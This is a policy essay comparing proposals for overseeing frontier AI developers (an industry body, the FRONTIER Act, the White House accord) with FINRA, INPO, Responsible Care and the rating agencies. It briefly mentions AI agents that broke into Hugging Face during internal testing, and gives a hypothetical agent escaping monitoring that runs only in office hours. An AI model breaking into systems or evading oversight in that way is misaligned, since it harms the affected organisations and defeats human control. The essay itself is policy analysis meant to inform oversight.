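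Under Anthropic's plan, if an evaluator lacked the time to do a proper job, the agency could treat that as a violation and hold up the developer's next models. This gives developers a strong reason to cooperate early, but a slow or overcautious evaluator could keep a safe model off the market for months. A deadline that the agency could extend once, with published reasons, would limit the harm from both rushed evaluations and long delays.

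Hiring private verifiers only partly solves the shortage of experts, because they can pay more than the government but would recruit from the same small group. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by delaying the duty to hire a verifier until at least a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that has room for clients, so the duty would never begin if good verifiers never appeared.

Political pressure is harder to deal with. A president who can dismiss the head of a testing office may want the office to go easy on a friendly company or make trouble for a hostile one. The FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to give written reasons for an emergency order and to first apply any relevant test methods the department had published. The secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary responsible for AI security, but could overrule that official.

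Anthropic's safeguards against political abuse are stronger because they would limit the agency to acting on a list of violations. However, the agency could not act on its own view of a model's risk, even if government scientists had seen a danger that the evaluator missed. The system would therefore depend more heavily on good evaluators.

This objection also has to be weighed against the government's improvised interventions in the summer of 2026. An industry body would not stop the government from intervening that way again. Even with an imperfect agency, a law that listed the grounds for intervention would probably leave developers less exposed to political favouritism than they are now.

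### Verifiers that compete for clients

A verifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to please them. Few companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's top thresholds. If there were six, and three verifiers had two clients each, a verifier would lose half its income when one client left. Even without offering bribes, developers could put pressure on verifiers by choosing whichever one had asked other developers the fewest difficult questions.

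California forbids payments that depend on the result of an assessment, but a developer can still drop a strict verifier the following year or hire none at all. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest companies to hire a verifier but lets them choose which one.

The bill's test of acceptable risk also leaves room for leniency, because it treats a developer's safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest verifiers could disagree widely about either the benefits or the risk, and a verifier that wanted to keep a client could pass a dangerous model by being optimistic about its medical benefits. Each verifier would also use its own benchmarks, so an outsider could not easily tell leniency from a difference in method. Nguyen and his co-authors would avoid this by having a separate group, free of industry money, define what counts as safe.

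To counter these pressures, the FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the threat that a verifier will lose its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the flaw and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a good reason to report flaws. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to check earlier findings, which might expose a lenient verifier before anyone was hurt. Without such checks, the threat would be weak, because serious failures are rare and may come years after approval.

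Lawsuits would add little accountability, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is probably necessary, since few organisations would accept work in which one missed danger could bankrupt them. But immunity this broad also protects careless verifiers.

Anthropic, which called the problem "evaluator shopping", suggested a more direct remedy. The government would rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases. Developers could pay into a common fund instead of paying their own evaluators. A strict evaluator would then lose nothing by upsetting a developer, though it might still hope for friendly treatment from the industry later. An industry body such as SAFA could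 collect the money, provided a public agency did the rating and assigning.

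## No joint body: each company answers for its own models

Some of the best-known opponents of a joint body run AI companies. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez of Cohere, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia each argued against letting the leading American developers coordinate on safety. Zuckerberg and Huang would leave each company responsible for its own models, while Gomez would accept common rules if someone other than those developers wrote them.

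### What Gomez, Zuckerberg and Huang want

Cohere, a Toronto company, builds AI systems for banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a post dated 13 September, Cohere's Gomez warned that cyberattacks were getting cheaper faster than defences were improving. He wrote that the need for guardrails "is not the dispute and never has been". He objected that companies that already dominated the market were asking for relief from competition law and offering to set the terms for everyone else. He thought "cartel" was the accurate word for this.

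Gomez does not want each company to make its own rules either. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he expected solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and wanted global coordination. In June, after talks at the G7, he had described broad support among politicians and company heads for democracies working together on standards, according to Fortune (2026).

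Zuckerberg responded to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in a post on X on 15 September. He argued that every lab already had reasons to train its models safely. A lab that neglected alignment (making a model behave as people intend) would fall behind its competitors, and one whose models caused harm would face "significant liability". Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer and, he wrote, "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would" (quoted in Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* reports that he also called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and said other labs could simply hire them too.

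Huang, whose company makes the chips that most developers use, objects to both the warnings about AI and the proposed response. On 14 September he said the prediction that AI could destroy humanity was "not grounded on science", The Straits Times reported. Days later he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

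At Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, Huang called safety an engineering problem. ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026) reported that he advised companies to move as fast as possible but pause if they sense they are losing control. Stanciuc's *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026) quoted him as rejecting new laws at the same appearance. He later told CNBC that developers did not need an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety, according to the Russian report *«Нам не нужны новые законы»* (2026). However, he supports outside auditors, according to Dina's *'Don't ship the product'* (2026), which draws on his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein.

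Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down, though supporters of a joint body have commercial interests too. Even if Huang's forecast for 2030 is right and nobody dies, agents that break into a hospital's or a bank's systems can do serious damage, and developers could reasonably want common rules to prevent that.

### Whether common rules would shut out rivals

Gomez supported his charge of a cartel with two historical cases. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it designated three firms as approved raters. It never published criteria for other firms to qualify, he wrote, and 25 years later there were still only three. (The SEC had approved a few others, but mergers brought the number back down.) In 1985 European carmakers obtained an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers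 needed control over who sold and serviced them.

The rating agencies resemble the auditors that SAFA would qualify, so small evaluators are the firms most likely to suffer in the same way. The carmakers used a real safety concern to gain power over other businesses, which makes them a closer match for the leading developers.

Opening a closed market later may do little good. Congress created a formal application process for rating agencies in 2006, and the SEC has since approved several more. Yet Moody's, S&P Global Ratings and Fitch still have about 95 percent of the global market, according to *Competition is not reform* (Ndlovu, 2026), an article about African government debt. This suggests that SAFA should publish its criteria for auditors before it approves the first one. A Canadian company might also worry that American assessors would favour American companies, since Ndlovu cited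 studies in which rating agencies tended to favour their home countries.

None of the three companies behind SAFA appears to have answered Gomez directly, but Hassabis's July plan contains a partial reply. It would give open-source developers seats on the board and exempt models below its capability thresholds, so a company with weaker models would have no tests to pay for.

An exemption may not protect a small company. Suppose a bank buys only models that a SAFA-approved auditor has examined. Even if Cohere were exempt, it could lose the bank's contract unless it paid for an examination that larger rivals had designed for their own models. Whether membership rules have shut out competitors in other industries is discussed later.

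Open-weight developers have another reason to worry about who writes the rules. Cohere sells models that customers run on their own computers, and has released some under permissive licences. Its co-founder Nick Frosst gave the reason in Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026): "A company or a country could just decide to turn off access one day." In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

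Frosst was talking about dependence on foreign suppliers, not SAFA, and a government had caused the outage. But his business shows what a careless standard could prohibit. If a rule required developers to be able to switch off a model after a serious incident, Cohere could not comply because its customers hold their own copies, although a company that ran the model on its own servers could.

Supporters could fairly reply that open-weight models need more testing before release because nobody can recall them. A rule limiting how much any model may help an attacker would allow for that without favouring one way of selling models. Such a rule would need open-weight developers' help, especially if Huang is right that open models grew from about 30 percent of adoption at the start of 2025 to about 70 percent by September 2026. Huang's company, Nvidia, publishes open models, so he has an interest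 in that figure, and popularity does not show which models are most dangerous.

The danger of exclusion is therefore a good reason to let more people write the rules and to publish the criteria. It gives little support to having no common rules, and Gomez does not claim that it does.

### When everyone relies on the same mistaken rule

The rating agencies also gave their top grade to securities backed by risky mortgages. Many institutions relied on those ratings, so the same misjudgement hurt them all at once. Similarly, if every AI developer used the same test for biological danger and that test had a blind spot, every dangerous model might pass.

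A calculation shows when this matters. Suppose six developers each have a model with the same hidden danger, any test has a 10 percent chance of missing it, and the developers' own tests fail independently of one another and of the shared test.

| | Six separate tests | One shared test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of dangerous models missed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Chance of missing at least one | 47% | 10% | 5% |
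| Chance of missing all six | 1 in a million | 10% | 1 in 10 million |

With separate tests, the developers almost never miss all six, but they miss at least one nearly half the time. The shared test misses either none or all of them. Separate tests are much safer if the harm comes from many systems failing together, as in the mortgage crisis, but the shared test is safer if one model is enough to help someone start an epidemic. The argument from a shared error is therefore weaker for biological weapons than for, say, a flaw that could make AI agents in many banks fail on the same day.

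Separate tests are also unlikely to be fully independent, since the developers hire from the same small group of experts and read the same research. Six companies with six auditors could therefore all make the same mistake. The three rating agencies were competitors and still misjudged the same securities, although the issuers paid all three, which may explain the failure better than a shared method does. Ndlovu argued that the method of rating matters more than who does the rating, and that no objective benchmark can settle which method is right.

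Separate tests can also expose errors. If two good tests disagree about similar models, the testers have a reason to look for the error, whereas a single test gives them nothing to compare. Hassabis would have the joint body replace its tests often, which would limit how long a blind spot lasted. A shared test could also be a minimum that developers supplement with their own tests. This combination does best in the table, but only if developers keep running their own tests after passing the shared one.

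### Liability and customers

Zuckerberg's argument would make a joint body unnecessary if it were right. The Muse delay is some evidence for it. Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some testing and releases in 2026 without waiting for their competitors, which shows that companies can hold back by themselves, at least for a while.

Zuckerberg reportedly warned Trump in August about the harm even a month's delay would do, which weakens the case for leaving each company to answer for its own models. If one month matters that much, a company has a strong reason not to stop alone, and this is the supporters' argument for a shared test. Zuckerberg might reply that a company can judge when its own delay is worthwhile and that a joint body would impose delays on everyone, but the company would still have that reason not to stop alone.

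Zuckerberg's prediction that the market will reward alignment is more convincing for accidents that hurt the buyer than for attacks on other people. A business will stop using an agent that deletes its files. It has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger design a pathogen, and no easy way to find out. A model that does exactly what its user wants may please customers and still be dangerous if the user is a criminal.

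The Hugging Face break-in did not fit the argument well either. The agents were still in internal testing, so no customer could have refused to buy them, and Huang's rule that a company should not release a product it is unsure of would have applied too late to prevent the break-in.

Lawsuits can help people who are not customers, but they usually come after the harm. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. If the claims were true, the prospect of being sued had not prevented years of harm. The damage from a catastrophe could also exceed everything the company owned, and a company has no reason to fear losing more than that in a lawsuit.

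Even companies that sell safety sometimes fail to provide it. Webtekno's *NVIDIA CEO'su Jensen Huang'dan Tepki Gören Açıklama*, a Turkish article on Huang's remarks, pointed out that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted flights around the world in 2024.

Suppliers might discipline developers where customers do not. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang said in October he would stop supplying a customer that built unsafe AI, though he set limits on this. Few developers could easily replace Nvidia's chips, so they might fear losing them more than being expelled from SAFA. But Nvidia would have to give up sales to carry out the threat. Relying on Nvidia would also leave one company to judge its own customers, which would concentrate private power even more than the arrangement Gomez opposes.

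Common standards could make liability work better. In a negligence case, a court must decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and an injured person can more easily argue that it didn't by pointing to a test that other developers routinely use. When Zuckerberg refers to "industry best practice", he already assumes that developers know what good practice is. Supporters of a joint body can therefore accept much of his argument and still want the body to write that practice down.

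### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is the existing arrangement closest to Zuckerberg's view. Its opening principle, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

The resemblance reflects Zuckerberg's role in shaping the pledge. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which relied on reporting in Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026), says that Zuckerberg discussed AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president the week before. He then spoke to Huang about a set of principles and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win their support.

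Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang signed with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that they attended the meeting and did not sign.

The accord puts four layers of control inside or around each company. On 3 December, officials and the signatories set dates for these layers, according to Reuters.

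| Layer | What each company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking or access | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and see that problems are fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
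| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive the teams' and auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Unlike Huang's rule about releases, the first layer covers training, so it addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The third layer is limited because the auditor checks only whether a company's controls work as the company intends. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer used earlier, monitors its agents only during office hours. If the monitoring works during those hours, an auditor could report that it operates as intended, even though an agent could escape at night. A good auditor would probably object, but the accord gives no common standard to cite.

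The accord has no legal force, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, complained on 2 October that it had no penalties and no timeline. The December dates provide a timeline, though the companies promised only to "aim" for the board meetings. His complaint about penalties still holds, because the White House announced none for missing a date. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name its members or explain how it would work.

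The companies would not act entirely alone even under this arrangement, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish standards. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and that the whole industry could join. But for now six large American companies would write the standards, and Cohere is not one of them. Gomez's question about who writes the rules therefore applies to the accord as much as to SAFA.

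The signatories also expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence in their technology. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord does not require the company to publish what they find. Customers need to see those reports if they are to discipline a careless developer, as Zuckerberg expects them to.

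## Can a body paid by its members hold them to its rules?

Under the White House accord, each company will pay the auditor that checks it. The industry would also provide most of the funding for Hassabis's body, and presumably for SAFA. Critics doubt that any organisation will punish the companies that fund it.

Three older organisations funded by their members offer some evidence. Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, nuclear power companies pay for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and American chemical companies ran a safety and pollution programme called Responsible Care through their trade association. The three differed greatly in how well they could make a member do something expensive.

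### What a penalty has to cost

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, belongs to a body that requires a month of testing before release. Skipping the testing would earn Alder an extra $500 million. The body fines members $50 million for a breach and catches half of all breaches, so Alder's expected fine is $25 million. If Alder cares only about money, it will skip the testing, for an expected net gain of $475 million.

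To deter Alder, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the $500 million gain. Catching more breaches would not be enough on its own, because Alder would gain from a breach even if the body caught every one. Taking back the $500 million whenever the body caught Alder would not be enough either, because that would cost Alder only $250 million on average.

| Chance that the body detects a breach | Fine needed to cancel a $500 million gain |
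|---|---|
| 100% | $500 million |
| 50% | $1 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion |

Losing customers can deter a company as effectively as a fine. If Alder makes $200 million a month from customers who buy only from members in good standing, and the body still catches half of breaches, a suspension of more than five months would deter Alder. If it makes only $50 million a month from those customers, the suspension would have to last more than 20 months.

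If the body is voluntary, Alder can also resign instead of paying a fine, so it will pay only if membership is worth more to it than the fine. If membership is worth $300 million to Alder, the body can't collect more than that, and if half of breaches are caught, the expected penalty for a breach is at most $150 million.

Real companies also worry about their reputations and their staff, and some executives would refuse to skip a safety test however much they stood to gain. Smaller penalties might therefore work. But the gap in the example is so wide that these motives would have to provide most of the reason to comply.

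### FINRA: compulsory membership and a public supervisor

A firm generally has to belong to FINRA to sell securities to the American public, so it cannot resign to escape a penalty and keep selling to the public. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts the membership at about 3,200 firms, with 630,000 registered staff.

FINRA had operating revenue of $1,663 million in 2025. About 60 percent came from regulatory fees, which depend on factors such as a firm's income, trading and staff size. Most of the rest came from charges for particular services, such as qualification exams, and from exchanges and other regulators that hire FINRA to do work for them. The regulatory fees average about $310,000 per member, though the largest firms pay far more. FINRA has so many members that it could lose almost any one of them with little effect on its income. If SAFA's three founders shared its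 costs equally, it would lose a third of its income when one of them left.

The industry has a say in how FINRA uses its powers. FINRA's board, made up of representatives of member firms and of the public, approves the budget, and people from member firms can help judge some disciplinary cases. As a check on this influence, FINRA must file any new or changed fee with the SEC, which publishes the filing for comment. The SEC also examines FINRA's budget, governance, pay and regulatory work, and Congress's audit office audits the SEC's oversight.

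FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of member firms in 2025, enough to reach about three in ten if it examined none of them twice. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations that had a specific cause. It ordered $17.1 million in restitution, suspended 235 people and barred 187. Four firms received suspensions, and FINRA expelled one. (Whether the Constitution allows a private body to hold such powers is discussed later.)

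The bars on individuals may be a stronger deterrent than the fines. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but it cannot easily compensate an executive for losing a career. Nothing known about SAFA suggests it could bar anyone from working in AI.

FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts that year's fines at $74.2 million. FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines, does not base pay on them, and may spend the money only on certain things, such as better technology and training. This removes the temptation to fine firms for the income. In the same year FINRA returned $150 million to its members in rebates, about twice what it took in fines. The comparison is not quite fair, because the rebates went to the membership at large and the fines came from firms and people who had broken rules, but it shows how small the fines are compared with the industry's ordinary payments.

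Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has called the fines too low. Kahn quotes him as saying that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations", which is Alder's calculation. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors, and whistleblowers have said it did little about problem brokers at the biggest companies.

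FINRA also gained the authority to label a high-risk brokerage "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it gave no firm the label in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that it thought should have received the label, based on public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and links to expelled firms. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it may gain from finding fault with brokers. Still, FINRA should explain why it asked for this power and then used it on none of the thousands of firms it oversees.

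FINRA's disciplinary cases also fell, from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a law firm's count in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The explanations in Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* include a shrinking number of firms, a strong stock market that gave investors less to complain about, and a preference for fixing problems over punishing them.

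In its reports, FINRA defends its approach in general terms. It says it puts restitution for harmed customers first where it can, sets fines according to the facts of each case, and has expanded a programme that lets firms correct possible systemic problems early and informally. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, since a firm is more likely to admit one if it expects help. But it does not address Bennett's complaint, which was about deliberate choices by large firms. The fall in cases is also inconclusive, because either better conduct or softer enforcement could have caused it.

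FINRA's record shows that a body funded by its industry can punish misconduct. Its record with the largest firms is less reassuring, which matters here because every frontier developer would be a large firm.

### INPO: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

The nuclear industry set up INPO in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Unlike FINRA, INPO does not publish its verdicts on particular plants, and it relies mainly on embarrassing chief executives to enforce its rules.

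INPO's inspection teams include staff on loan from other nuclear companies, who know from their own plants where people cut corners. After an inspection, INPO gives the plant a confidential numerical grade and presents its findings to the company's chief executive in person. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* describes the feedback as sometimes painful.

Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that the executives also attend a closed session at a yearly conference, where INPO ranks their performance from best to worst. The chief executive at the bottom has to face the others, who have good reason to be angry.

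They are angry because they fear that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. *Hostages of Each Other*, the 1994 book that the political scientist Joseph Rees named for this fear, uses it to explain how the nuclear industry changed after Three Mile Island. In Rees's account, industry leaders came to see that each company's future depended on the worst operator, so helping or shaming that operator was in everyone's interest.

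INPO can also cost a company money. The nuclear industry's collectively owned insurer considers a plant's INPO grade when it sets the plant's insurance costs. World Nuclear News reported that during INPO's first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific safety problems. Nuclear utility executives held every seat on the board that backed these decisions, so INPO was evidently able to be strict without the independent majority that Hassabis wanted for his body.

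In an insider's account, Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributed its success partly to its independence from the board, the members and the regulator, its tough language, and its concern with nuclear safety "and nothing else". Wolak and Taylor, who compared the regulation of risk in nuclear power and finance, also credited INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can shut a plant, stands behind INPO. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of the chemical industry, reports that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. It quotes Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A plant manager who ignored INPO's private advice knew that the commission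 might step in.

The commission still did its own inspections, however. In 1991 GAO, Congress's audit office, found no evidence that the commission was using INPO's evaluations as a substitute, although it had access to them. But the commission had sometimes skipped issuing a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. After the BP oil spill of 2010, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that this body would also be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

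The main drawback of INPO's method is secrecy. Retire Nine Mile One, a citizens' group that wanted a New York reactor closed, complained to a senator that INPO forbade the public release of its reports and did not have to share its findings with the commission. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also prevents people who live beside a reactor from finding out that it came last in the ranking.

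It is hard to show that INPO made plants safer, because nearly all the companies joined at once and researchers have no comparable group of non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted this difficulty for self-regulation in concentrated industries generally in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* The federal regulator was also under pressure to improve after Three Mile Island, so INPO's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's. A joint AI body that every frontier developer joined on the same day would be just as hard to evaluate.

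Like the nuclear companies, frontier developers are few, and one developer's failure can lead to calls for new rules for the whole industry, as happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But King and Lenox, again drawing on Rees, pointed out that government regulation had reduced competition among nuclear companies. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but did not usually lose its customers to another utility. If Alder stopped, it could lose its customers within weeks, and rivals that were glad to share safety advice might still welcome the stoppage.

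### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, polls found that 58 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of the chemical industry, up from 40 percent ten years earlier. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, had launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

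The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without stating how much. King and Lenox observed that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves every year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

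King and Lenox tested whether the members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions, for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the expected emissions for a plant of a given size and line of business, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. They measured a company's improvement as the change in its average score from one year to the next.

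Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a twentieth of the typical spread in companies' scores each year. A second comparison used total emissions before and after the programme began. After 1990, the yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about two among members.

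When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because this method depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They advised caution about claiming that Responsible Care did harm, and were more confident that it had not helped members improve faster than others. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the programme may have contributed by drawing attention to companies that had stayed out. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox later credited the fall mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. In the same article, the industry responded that it had since replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification.

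Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought the earlier study's output data were unreliable. A plant whose production had fallen by 20 percent might report the ratio of its new output to its old as 0.8, 8 or 80. They were also concerned that companies choose whether to join. If those that join find it hardest to cut pollution, a simple comparison with non-members makes the programme look worse than it is.

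To deal with this, they looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. Suppose local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to cut pollution there. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Comparing such plants with similar ones owned by non-members gives a better estimate of the effect of membership. The method assumes that cleaner techniques do not spread from New Jersey to Louisiana within the company.

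Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied this approach to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so joining set a plant back by about four years. King and Lenox had suggested a possible reason why membership might have this effect. They thought it worked as a kind of insurance, because a company that can point to a respected code faces less pressure from outsiders and may make less effort to cut pollution.

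### Why the accident results look better

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a 69 percent reduction. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

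The 69 percent figure is much less certain than it sounds. The slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) show that member plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.6 a year per 100 plants against 1.1. The 69 percent comes from a model of what would have happened to the members without the programme, which puts their rate at 4.3. For a narrower group, accidents involving process safety or breaches relevant to the codes, the model's estimate without the programme is 6.7. The two estimates cannot both be right, because the narrower group is part of the total.

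The study is based on only 304 accidents. Its main results meet only a loose test of statistical significance, and the effect on fatal accidents fails even that test. When the economists instead matched each member plant with a similar non-member, they estimated a smaller benefit of 0.66 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants. A modest benefit seems plausible, but the larger estimate is weak evidence for an argument about AI.

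If the difference between accidents and pollution is real, the most likely explanation is self-interest. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its own workers and raises its insurance bill. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argued that managers can often prevent one fairly cheaply by being more attentive, which the programme encouraged through audits and meetings where chief executives compared their records. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment. Several of the chemicals were unregulated, and the people who breathed them usually couldn't make the company pay for the harm.

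The rules proposed for frontier AI divide in a similar way. A developer that protects its model's parameters from thieves is guarding its own property, so a code and some peer pressure might be enough. On the evidence from Responsible Care, an industry body without penalties would be worst at enforcing rules that mainly protect strangers, such as delaying a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

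### What changed when outsiders had to certify the members

Outsiders had reason to doubt the companies' reports on themselves. In 1992 a consumer group telephoned 192 Responsible Care plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. In 1996 the association began sending people from other member companies to review each firm's procedures. When the consumer group repeated its calls two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

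The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, approved compulsory certification by independent auditors in 2002 and required it from 2005. Every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Critics had asked for this reform. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's warning was about programmes without outside certification, like the old version of Responsible Care. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King still lists impartial checking among the features effective programmes share.

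Third-party certification made no difference that researchers could detect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no clear average effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no clear average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Because the data were noisy, certification could have produced a small improvement that neither study detected.

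One possible reason is that the auditors certified companies' management systems, and a plant can keep excellent records without reducing its emissions. Another is that there was less left to gain, because by 2002, according to the 2014 draft by Li and colleagues, US law already required much of what the programme demanded. In the same draft, they repeated the comparison of accidents for 1995 to 2010 and found that members, certified or not, no longer did significantly better than other companies. Either the benefit was limited to the early years or the rest of the industry had learned the same lessons.

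The White House accord also relies on auditors who check a company's internal controls. Responsible Care tried a similar approach with about 160 companies, and several years of data from it give little reason to expect much from the accord unless its auditors also measure what the models do.

### Credit-rating agencies and the choice of evaluator

The rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities relied on the issuing banks for income, and each bank could choose which agency to hire. That choice can produce lenient results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three auditors each have a 50 percent chance of passing a borderline model, and their judgements are independent. A developer assigned one auditor passes half the time. A developer that can get preliminary opinions from all three and hire the most favourable fails only if all three would fail the model, so its chance of passing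 rises to 87.5 percent.

A brokerage cannot reject FINRA's examiner and hire a more lenient one, and a nuclear company cannot go elsewhere for a better grade than INPO gave it. Members can still press for a smaller budget or weaker rules, but they have to do so together and partly in public, whereas an issuer of securities could easily switch rating agencies on its own. An AI body that tests models itself would face the same collective pressure from its members. If it instead approved a list of auditors for developers to choose from, each developer could look for the most lenient one.

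A body could keep several auditors and still avoid the banks' problem by assigning auditors at random, as Anthropic suggested for government-rated evaluators. It would also need to stop developers from seeking private opinions first.

### Which features the AI proposals have

FINRA and INPO differ from the early form of Responsible Care and from the rating agencies in three ways. Companies in FINRA and INPO could not easily leave, people they had not chosen examined what they actually did, and a public authority was ready to act when private pressure failed, with penalties that could close a business. The number of independent board members distinguishes the two groups less clearly, because INPO's board is made up of executives. The pattern is suggestive at best because it rests on only a handful of industries, and other differences, such as how fiercely the members compete, may matter as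 much.

| Proposal | Can a company stay out? | Who picks the checker? | Heaviest consequence for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, voluntary phase | Yes | The body does its own tests | None proposed |
| Hassabis's body, mandatory phase | Only by not selling in the United States | The body does its own tests | No US sales until the model passes |
| SAFA | Yes | Undecided | Undecided |
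| White House accord | Yes | Each company | None |
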